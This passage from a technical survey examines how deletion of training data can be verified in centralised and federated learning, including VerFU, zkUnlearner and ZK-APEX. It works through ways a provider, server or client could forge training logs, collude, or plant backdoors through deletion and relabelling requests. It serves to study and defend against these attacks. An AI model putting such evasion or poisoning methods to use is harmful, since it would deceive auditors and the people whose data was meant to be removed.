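where m is the minibatch size and P the number of steps the provider can compute in parallel. If one record out of 50,000 has to go, p is about 0.003, and the cost is about 1% of retraining even without parallel computing. If 2% has to go, it is 93% without parallel computing and 19% with five processes. Nearly every minibatch then contains a deleted record, so most of the saving comes from the parallel work, which uses more machines or a busier one. In the paper's timing test, five processes shared one graphics card, and log forging was the fastest method but saved less than the formula predicts.

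The backdoor test catches log forging. With 30 patched test images, the chance that the verifier would clear the forged model was below 10⁻¹⁵ on all three datasets. A provider could use log forging only against a verifier who re-runs the log and doesn't test the model.

Even then, the tolerance has to be above zero, since the nudged models don't follow exactly from one another. In the experiments, most errors were below 10⁻³. The paper proves that a small enough learning rate brings the error under any positive tolerance, and tests on MNIST support this. For a small tolerance ε, its condition requires a learning rate of roughly ε/(3B), so tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would require a learning rate about a thousand times lower. The provider would have to use that rate in the original training, because the forged log reuses those steps, and training might then take far too long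 or never converge.

### How strict the tolerance has to be

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding error in honest recomputation by repeating logged training steps ten times for four models, including on a different graphics card. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the error was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. A verifier who tolerates errors of 10⁻³ therefore allows at least a thousand times more error than rounding produced in these tests.

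They then ran Thudi and colleagues' attack and found that the nearest-neighbour swap from the 2024 paper did about as well. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers. When it had to replace one image, the ratio ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000. Images that the model already classified confidently were easier to replace because they barely affect the gradient. But the forger has to replace a deleted image every time it appears in the log, including early in training, when there are few such images.

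These results largely answer the published forging attacks, as long as the verifier sets the tolerance well, which is hard. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier who measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on one card and uses that as the limit. An honest provider who trained on another card could produce an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. Training with less precise numbers raises honest errors to as much as 6 × 10⁻⁴. In one such format, a forged single image sometimes produced no more error than an honest re-run, so a provider that expected to forge might choose that format.

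Honest re-runs matched exactly when they used the same hardware, the same software and settings that fix the order of operations. A verifier could therefore treat any mismatch as a sign of forging, but lookalike retraining would still pass.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They ask how much of the space of possible records consists of records that could replace a given one with an error of at most ε. Their general bound on this volume is proportional to

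ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of features and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on the gradient. With d − r = 20 and ε = 0.01, the factor is 10⁻²⁰. A randomly drawn record would almost never work, so a forger would need unusual records, and statistical tests on the logged minibatches might expose them.

Dixit and colleagues are right that forgeries are rare among records drawn at random, but a provider can search for them and needs only one for each deleted record. A dataset may also contain near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same scene. A single duplicate is a perfect substitute even though it takes up no volume.

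### What a federated server could do

These results all assume a single trainer that holds all the data. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a federated server forges its training history, so applying the results to federated learning is an inference.

A federated server holds no records, so it can't search for records similar to the deleted ones or compute gradients on substitute minibatches. The verifier can't re-run a client's local training without that client's data, but it can re-run the averaging in each round if the server logs the global models, the clients' updates and the weights used to average them. To forge a log, the server would have to reach the same global models without the departing client's updates, which it can try to do by choosing, reweighting or omitting other clients' updates.

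Suppose A, B and C hold equally many examples and send updates of 1, 4 and 4. The average update moves the model by 3. Without C, the average would be 2.5. But if the server claims that B has twice as many examples as A, the weighted average of A's and B's updates is (1 + 8)/3 = 3, so a log that omits C still reproduces the old model. To catch this, a verifier needs a record of the clients' example counts from before the deletion.

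Reweighting fails when the departing client's update is unusual. If A and B send 0 and C, the departing client, sends 4.5, every weighted average of the remaining updates is 0. Reweighting is also much harder with a neural network. With nine remaining clients, the server can adjust at most nine weights, but the result has to match a step with millions of parameters. A provider choosing 1,000 images out of 60,000 has far more combinations to try. With thousands of similar phones the server could get closer, but each phone's update would then make so little difference that the server would gain little by forging its removal.

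Averaging is also simple arithmetic, with far less room for rounding differences than training, so a verifier could set the tolerance close to zero and expose approximate forgeries. The verifier would still need to know that the logged updates are the ones the clients sent. The client hash commitments in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* would help with this and limit omission and reweighting.

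The federated counterpart of lookalike retraining would pass a deletion check even with a strict tolerance. The server would retrain without the departing client but keep picking the clients whose stored updates most resembled that client's. Every update in the log would be genuine, and because FedAvg picks clients at random, the bias could look like chance. Judging by the centralised results, the server would probably gain little.

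Collusion is the more serious threat, because it needs no similar data. Suppose clients A, B and C send updates of 0, 0 and 4.5, which move the model by their average, 1.5. After C leaves, the server can work out from C's stored update that B has to send 3, since (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. If B agrees, the rebuilt model matches the old one exactly. Nobody can show that B's update is false without B's data. The server might not need a willing client if it can register a fake one. Hashes don't help if the update B commits to is already false.

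Requiring the server to use only updates from the original training would stop this, because B committed to those updates before C left. But FedEraser and FedRecover need fresh updates to rebuild an accurate model, and an accomplice can exploit these.

The departing client has some advantages over the customer of a centralised provider. It receives the global model, so it can confirm that the last model in the log is the one in use and measure how far the model has moved since before the deletion. If the server has only rewritten its log, the model will have barely moved, although an honest removal may also change little when other clients hold similar data. If B reproduces all of C's updates, it also reproduces C's marker. The server could avoid this by leaving out the round in which C planted the marker, and it knows which round that is if C announced its departure as VeriFi requires.

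Nguyen and colleagues expect some federations to let the departing client carry out the unlearning. The server would then have much less to forge, but it and the other clients would need proof that the departing client computed its update correctly and used only the data it wanted to remove.

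## Cryptographic proof that a contribution was removed

A departing client can't re-run the other clients' training, so it needs another way to check that the server computed its result from the updates they actually sent. Cryptography provides two tools for this. A commitment is a short value that fixes a client's data or update without revealing it, so the client can't replace it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly on committed inputs without revealing anything else about those inputs.

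### A hash that adds up

An ordinary hash turns data into a short code, and any change to the data gives an unrelated code. With a linear homomorphic hash, multiplying the hashes of two updates gives the hash of their sum. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses the simplest form, hashing a number x as gˣ. Since gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ, anyone who holds the two hashes can check a claimed sum without seeing x or y.

For an update with many parameters, each parameter has its own base:

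hash(update) = g₁^(first value) × g₂^(second value) × …

Suppose the bases are 2 and 3, and every result is the remainder after division by 23. Clients A and B stay in the federation. Client C is leaving, so the server has to subtract the total of C's past updates.

| | Values | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A's update | (1, 2) | 2¹ × 3² = 18 |
| B's update | (4, 1) | 2⁴ × 3¹ = 48, remainder 2 |
| C's past total | (2, 1) | 2² × 3¹ = 12 |
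| A + B − C | (3, 2) | 2³ × 3² = 72, remainder 3 |

C needs only the three hashes and the server's result. It calculates 18 × 2 / 12 = 3, which matches the hash of the server's result, (3, 2). If the server had left C's total in, its result would be (5, 3), which has a hash of 13, and C would notice the mismatch.

With numbers this small, the server could still cheat, because (0, 1) also has a hash of 3. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second vector with the same hash. That would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of doing so.

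*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) traces the use of such hashes in federated learning to two systems from 2020, VerifyNet and VeriFL, which let clients check ordinary aggregation. VerFU applies the idea to removing a contribution.

### How VerFU checks a removal

*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) presents VerFU, a system designed for drone networks. A drone hosts the server, and its clients are vehicles, cameras and phones that pass through its coverage area. An outside company may operate the drone and want to keep a valuable client's contribution.

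Each client keeps a running total of its own updates. In the round in which C leaves:

1. Every client hashes what it is about to send. For A and B this is a new update, and for C it is the running total. Each client sends the server a commitment to its hash, and the server passes the commitments on to everyone.
2. The clients encrypt their values and send them, with a flag that is +1 for a client that stays and −1 for one that leaves.
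3. The server adds the updates from A and B and subtracts C's total without decrypting anything. It can do this because VerFU uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum.
4. The clients decrypt the result and use it to update the model.
5. The clients open their commitments by revealing the hashes. C checks that each hash fits its commitment, combines the hashes as in the example and compares the outcome with the hash of the decrypted result.

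The clients commit before they see the result, so nobody can adjust a hash to fit it. Under Xu and colleagues' security theorem, the server has only a negligible chance of making C accept a false result if the discrete logarithm problem is hard and the commitment scheme is secure. C doesn't need its old data or have to plant a marker.

The simulation had 500 clients, of which 20 trained a small image network in each of 100 rounds. On MNIST, the final check took 11.5 seconds and added less than 1 KB of traffic, not counting the roughly 12 seconds a client spent making its hash and commitment. Encryption raised the traffic from 6.2 MB to 74.4 MB and accounted for nearly all of the client's 2,089 seconds of computing. It is unclear from the tables whether these figures cover one round or the whole run. If they cover one round, a vehicle might leave the drone's coverage area before it finished.

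C also has to open one commitment for every client in the round. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) criticises an earlier scheme built on hashes and commitments because the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of users. VerFU probably has the same problem, which a test with 20 clients per round would not reveal.

Xu and colleagues compare VerFU's 11.5 seconds with 104 seconds for re-running a training log and 1,831 seconds for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The other two methods check the training itself, while VerFU checks one sum, so the comparison shows how much time is saved by proving less.

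### What VerFU takes for granted

VerFU assumes that all clients are honest and that the server cheats only when it handles deletion requests. Without these assumptions, the check can pass in several cases where it should fail.

C supplies its own running total, and the protocol doesn't compare it with what C sent in earlier rounds. A malicious client could commit to any vector, and the server would subtract it and pass the check. Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of risk, in which clients that carry out unlearning themselves use it to hide the injection of poisoned updates. The other parties could use the hash to detect this, by checking that the product of the hashes of C's past updates equals the hash of the total C supplies. But clients would have to commit to their updates in every round, and VerFU's overhead tables show no commitment traffic in runs where no client leaves.

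All the clients share one decryption key, so a server with a single accomplice among them can read everyone's updates. The accomplice could also undo the removal by decrypting C's earlier updates, which the server has received, adding their total to its own new update and committing to the sum. Every hash would match, but C's contribution would still be in the model.

The server may not need an accomplice if it waits one round. It still holds C's encrypted total, which it cannot read but can add to the next encrypted sum. C has left by then, and the remaining clients check nothing in a round when no one leaves. VerFU rules this out only by assuming that the server runs ordinary rounds honestly. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, had already warned that a one-off proof is not enough, because a provider can put the data back later.

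The commitment scheme is another weak point. Whoever holds its secret trapdoor can open a commitment to any value. Xu and colleagues don't say who creates the trapdoor. If the server does, it can leave C's total in, wait for the hashes and replace A's hash with one that makes the check succeed. Someone C trusts would have to generate the parameters and destroy the trapdoor.

A linear hash can also verify only sums, so VerFU can't be combined with the median or Krum. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses more general proofs to cover a server that filters out suspicious updates. The server proves that it applied the published threshold to every update and that the released model combines exactly those that passed. Clients authenticate their submissions, so the server can't replace a commitment. However, the server sees every update unencrypted.

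### Proving that the model was retrained

VerFU proves that a contribution was subtracted, while zkUnlearner, which Wang, Wu and colleagues presented in September 2025, proves that a trainer retrained the model from scratch without the deleted records. zkUnlearner is mainly for a single trainer that holds several owners' data.

The trainer commits to the dataset and the finished model, and writes out the training as a series of additions and multiplications. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the verifier that these operations turn the committed data into the committed model, without revealing the data or the model.

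To delete records, the trainer adds a committed list of bits, one per record, and multiplies each record's effect by its bit. For a model that is a single number w, trained on the records x₁, x₂ and x₃ to minimise half the squared distance, the gradient becomes:

gradient = [b₁ × (w − x₁) + b₂ × (w − x₂) + b₃ × (w − x₃)] / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

If the records are 0, 0 and 9, the best fit is 3. With all bits set to 1, the gradient at 3 is (3 + 3 − 6) / 3 = 0, so the model stays there. If the owner of the 9 asks for its deletion, the third bit becomes 0 and the gradient is (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so the model moves towards 0. The owner checks and signs the commitment to the bits before retraining starts.

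The scheme by Eisenhofer and colleagues instead moves the hashes of deleted records from a training list to a public list of deletions, so everyone can see which entries were deleted and how many. The series of operations also changes with each deletion, and some proof systems then need a new set-up that takes a lot of computation. In zkUnlearner, neither the data nor the operations change, and the bits stay hidden.

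To stop the trainer from restoring deleted data, zkUnlearner combines each new list of bits with the previous one and counts a record only if its bit is 1 in both, so a bit that is 0 stays 0. This addresses the objection to one-off proofs, at least for every model the trainer has to provide a proof for.

### Random minibatches and near-duplicates

A trainer can forge a training log because it chooses its own minibatches. zkUnlearner requires the trainer to draw them with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to generate an unpredictable number and a proof that the number is correct for that key. If one of 1,024 records is deleted and each minibatch has ten records, a forger who can choose freely has about 3 × 10²³ minibatches to try in each step. With public randomness, a whole pass through the data has 103 minibatches, and the trainer can't change them.

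Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that this makes forging much less likely, but they don't calculate how likely it remains. The key and the inputs to the function have to be fixed in advance, since a trainer that could try thousands of keys would regain some control over which records are picked. The formula for picking a record has a small error. It takes the remainder after dividing by one less than the number of records, so one record is never picked.

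Even with random selection, retraining will use near-duplicates of a deleted record. zkUnlearner therefore includes a proof that flags every record whose gradient is within a set distance of the deleted record's. How to treat flagged records is unresolved. A rule that removed them could delete other people's legitimate contributions, and a malicious owner could exploit it to do so deliberately. The presence of a near-duplicate is also not evidence of cheating, because an honest trainer would have kept it too.

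### What a proof of retraining costs

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured one training step on 50 records. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, generating the proof took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Detecting near-duplicates for a simpler linear model took another 0.62 seconds. Regardless of the number of steps, the proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to check. The bit list added 1.6% to the size of the computation for a linear model and 0.17% for the network.

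The paper calls these proving times practical, but the network has only four inputs and about 40 parameters. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The experiments include no image models. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours for this network.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ZK-APEX* how long it would take to prove that a large model had been retrained. They measured the proving time for one image on ViT-B/16, an image model that uses the same transformer design as language models, and multiplied it by the number of images that retraining would process. The total was 25 million hours, or more than 2,800 years on one machine. Better proof systems will shorten this, but the time would have to fall by far more than a factor of ten before a hospital could use such a proof.

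### When the clients have to prove

In a federation, the server has no data and can't prove anything about training. Wang, Wu and colleagues discuss this case in a short paragraph, without an experiment. Since the clients compute the gradients, they have to supply the proofs.

Each remaining client would commit to its data before the original training and prove, in every round of the retraining, that its update came from that data. The server would then only have to show that it had added the updates correctly, for which a linear hash might be enough. An accomplice could no longer make up an update to hide the removal, as in the example of the forging server, because its data would not produce that update. The proofs would also stop BadUnlearn as published, because its attackers calculate their updates from a formula instead of by training. They would have to poison the model through data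 they had already committed to.

The remaining clients, which are the parties least able to handle the extra computation, would have to generate proofs because another client had left, and a phone would have to prove each step of its local training. *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) describes three protocols in which clients already prove their local computation, all with Groth16, the proof system that zkUnlearner uses. In these protocols, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) aggregates the updates, so the result is only as trustworthy as the blockchain.

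### Requests to delete data that was never used

Committing to the training data also protects the server. FedMUA and the attack by Huang, Liu and colleagues both depend on deletion requests for records that were never in the training set. If each client sends the server a commitment to every record before training starts, the server can reject requests that don't match a commitment. For example, if a bank committed to the record (1, 0), the server can reject a later request to delete (0.6, 0.8) instead.

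In zkUnlearner, the owner requests removal by naming positions in its committed list. The request contains no records, so it couldn't include altered ones or invented ones like those in the attack on ridge classifiers. Identifying a record by its position instead of its contents also avoids the problem of honest people who hold a slightly different copy of a photo.

The commitments have to include a random number. If a record consists of 20 yes/no answers, there are only about a million possible records, so a server that held plain hashes could hash every possible record and find the client's data by comparing the results.

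A commitment shows that a record existed before training, but not that the client trained on it. An attacker could commit to a genuine record and an altered one, train only on the genuine one and later ask the server to delete the altered one. Preventing this requires the computationally heavy client proofs. Even without them, commitments would make FedMUA harder, because the attacker would have to choose its victim and prepare the altered records before training instead of afterwards.

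None of this would stop BadFU. Its attacker deletes records that it did commit to and train on, so every check and proof would pass. Hiding the deletions might even help the attacker, because the other clients couldn't see that it had withdrawn hundreds of records at once.

zkUnlearner's relabelling function could make the attack simpler. The bits can change labels as well as remove whole records or single features, and Wang, Wu and colleagues allow an owner to combine all three kinds of change in one request. The paper intends relabelling for correcting mistakes, but an attacker could commit to patched photographs of frogs with the correct label and, once the partners have accepted the model, ask to have them relabelled as aeroplanes. A federation using zkUnlearner would have to restrict relabelling or inspect it separately.

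### A client that proves it has forgotten (ZK-APEX)

ZK-APEX reverses the roles, so that phones prove removal to the company that trained the model. The company distributes the model to phones, and each phone adapts its copy to its owner's private data. If the company later has to delete some of its own training data, it can update its own model, but the adapted copies still contain what the original learned from that data. A phone might ignore the deletion request or falsely report that it complied, so the company wants proof of removal from each phone, without seeing the personal model.

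The method has two parts:

1. The company estimates, for each weight in certain layers, how much the model's error on the deleted data would rise if that weight were zero. It publishes a mask of the highest-scoring weights, 4% of those in the targeted layers.
2. Each phone sets these weights to zero and adjusts the others so that the model still works on its owner's data. It then proves that it applied the mask and calculated the adjustment by the agreed rule.

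Suppose the personal model has two weights, 2 and 1, and the mask removes the first. Changing the weights by a and b raises the error on the owner's data by a² + ab + b². The mask fixes a at −2. If the second weight stays the same, the error rises by 4. The best adjustment is b = 1, which makes the second weight 2 and limits the rise to 3. The proof only has to show that a + 2b = 0, which holds where the error is smallest, and doesn't have to repeat the search for b. It therefore takes much less computation than a proof of training, which would have to cover every training step.

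Maheri and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16, adapted from ordinary photographs to sketches.

| | Accuracy on data to forget | Accuracy on the owner's data | Time to generate proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5% | 81.0% | – |
| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 1.5 hours |
| ZK-APEX | 50.2% | 80.9% | 2 hours |
| Retraining from scratch | 50.1% | 81.0% | 25 million hours (estimate) |

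The results are close to retraining on both measures. A membership attack scored only 54 out of 100 before unlearning, where 50 is random guessing, so there was little to remove. It scored 50.2 afterwards. On a small language model, the adjustment recovered only about 70% of the accuracy lost to the mask.

Each proof was about 400 MB and took ten minutes to check. For a million phones, the company would receive 400 TB of proofs, and checking them one after another would take 19 years. It could spread the work over many machines and process deletions in batches, as Maheri and colleagues suggest, but checking would still be expensive.

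The proof also relies on inputs that it doesn't verify. The phone commits to its personal model beforehand, and Maheri and colleagues assume that another protocol has established that this model is the real one. Without that check, a phone could unlearn a dummy model.

The formula for the rise in error also comes from the phone. The circuit checks the adjustment against the formula's coefficients, which the phone has committed to, but none of the listed constraints ties those coefficients to the owner's data. In the example, a phone could claim that the rise is 30a² + 10ab + b². The condition then becomes 10a + 2b = 0, so with a = −2, b = 10 would pass the check. A dishonest phone could therefore change the remaining weights by a large amount and might restore some of what the mask removed. Proving that the coefficients were calculated correctly would fix this but would require more computation.

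### Ledgers, secure hardware and tests of the model

Proofs are one of four kinds of evidence in VERIFUL, the framework for verifiable federated unlearning that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in October 2025. The framework distinguishes correctness, which means that the parties followed the agreed procedure, from completeness, which means that the deleted data no longer influences the model. People often use "verified" for both.

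| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and commitments | That the parties followed the agreed procedure | That the procedure removes the influence |
| Secure hardware | That a protected part of the processor loaded the expected code | That the code ran to the end without interference |
| Ledger | Who requested and reported what, and when | That the reported results are correct |
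| Tests of the model | Whether an attack or a marker still finds traces of the data | That the server ran the procedure |

The hardware option is much faster than a proof, but its protected memory is too small for large models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using it for fragments of a model or for the aggregation step.

A ledger helps against a server that delays or ignores requests, because each request has a time and a signature that the server can't delete. Nguyen and colleagues propose a private blockchain that stores hashes of the updates, with the encrypted updates kept elsewhere. The provider and one or two large clients would run it, using Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance to agree on each entry. That protocol needs at least four participants to tolerate one that lies, so two or three would not be enough. A consortium of hospitals would have to let more of its members help run the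 blockchain.

The framework's example threshold for completeness is a drop of more than 90% in performance on the deleted data. This is a poor test because an honest server would fail it whenever other clients held similar data, as in the experiment with the digit zero. The framework also lists distance from a retrained model, which is a better measure but requires the retraining that the faster method was supposed to avoid.

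Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a group of cancer centres in which one hospital deletes some patients' records and the others check proofs and then test the model. The example is hypothetical, and they report no experiment. Combining proofs with tests is sensible because each covers what the other misses, but proofs for large models would still be too slow, so for now a hospital would mostly have to rely on the tests.

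### Correct removal and actual forgetting

VerFU proves the same kind of subtraction that failed in the example with A, B and C, so a removal can be correct without being complete. After two rounds with C, the model is at 2.25. If C leaves in the third round under VerFU, A and B each send −1.125 and C sends its total of 8.25. The server calculates −1.125 − 1.125 − 8.25 = −10.5, divides by three and moves the model to −1.25. Retraining without C gives 0. The check accepts −1.25, and it would reject the update leading to 0 even if the server had retrained to get it.

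The subtraction also assumes that every round has the same number of clients. If C trained in rounds with 10 clients and leaves in a round with 20, the server divides C's total by 20, even though each update was divided by 10 when it was added. Half of C's direct contribution stays in the model, and the check still passes. This would be normal in a drone network, where the number of clients changes constantly.

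Xu and colleagues report that the model recovered within two to four rounds after a departure and was 98.33% accurate on MNIST when 40% of the clients had left, compared with 98.80% when none had. These figures don't measure how well the model forgot the removed contributions, and the experiments include no membership attack or comparison with a retrained model. Later rounds of training may well repair most of the subtraction's error, as they would in the example, but the proof doesn't cover that.

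The proof in ZK-APEX also shows only that the phone applied the agreed method, as Maheri and colleagues acknowledge. They use experiments to assess forgetting.

A proof of exact retraining is much stronger, but even exact retraining can leave a trace of the deleted record. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that this can happen when other people's deletion requests depend on the published model. Suppose that customers from one region tend to withdraw their data whenever a bank's model rates their region poorly. One person's record lowers the region's rating, and several customers withdraw. The bank then deletes that person's record and retrains exactly without it. The new model is still trained on few customers from that region, so someone who knows how they react to poor ratings can infer what the deleted record was like.

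A proof about the new model also doesn't show that the old one was deleted. Maheri and colleagues exclude secure erasure from their guarantee, because a phone may keep an archived copy of its model and proving that copy's deletion often requires special hardware. They promise instead that all later predictions and updates must refer to the committed, unlearned model. The company could enforce this by demanding a proof with each prediction, but it couldn't do so for a phone that used the old copy offline.

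Every client that received the global model before the removal may have kept a copy, which may reveal information about the departed client. The server may have kept a copy too, and methods such as FedEraser require an archive of the clients' updates. Nguyen and colleagues include reversibility as a goal of their framework, so that a client can withdraw its deletion request. To restore the model, the server would have to store checkpoints from before the deletion, which contain the influence the client asked it to remove.
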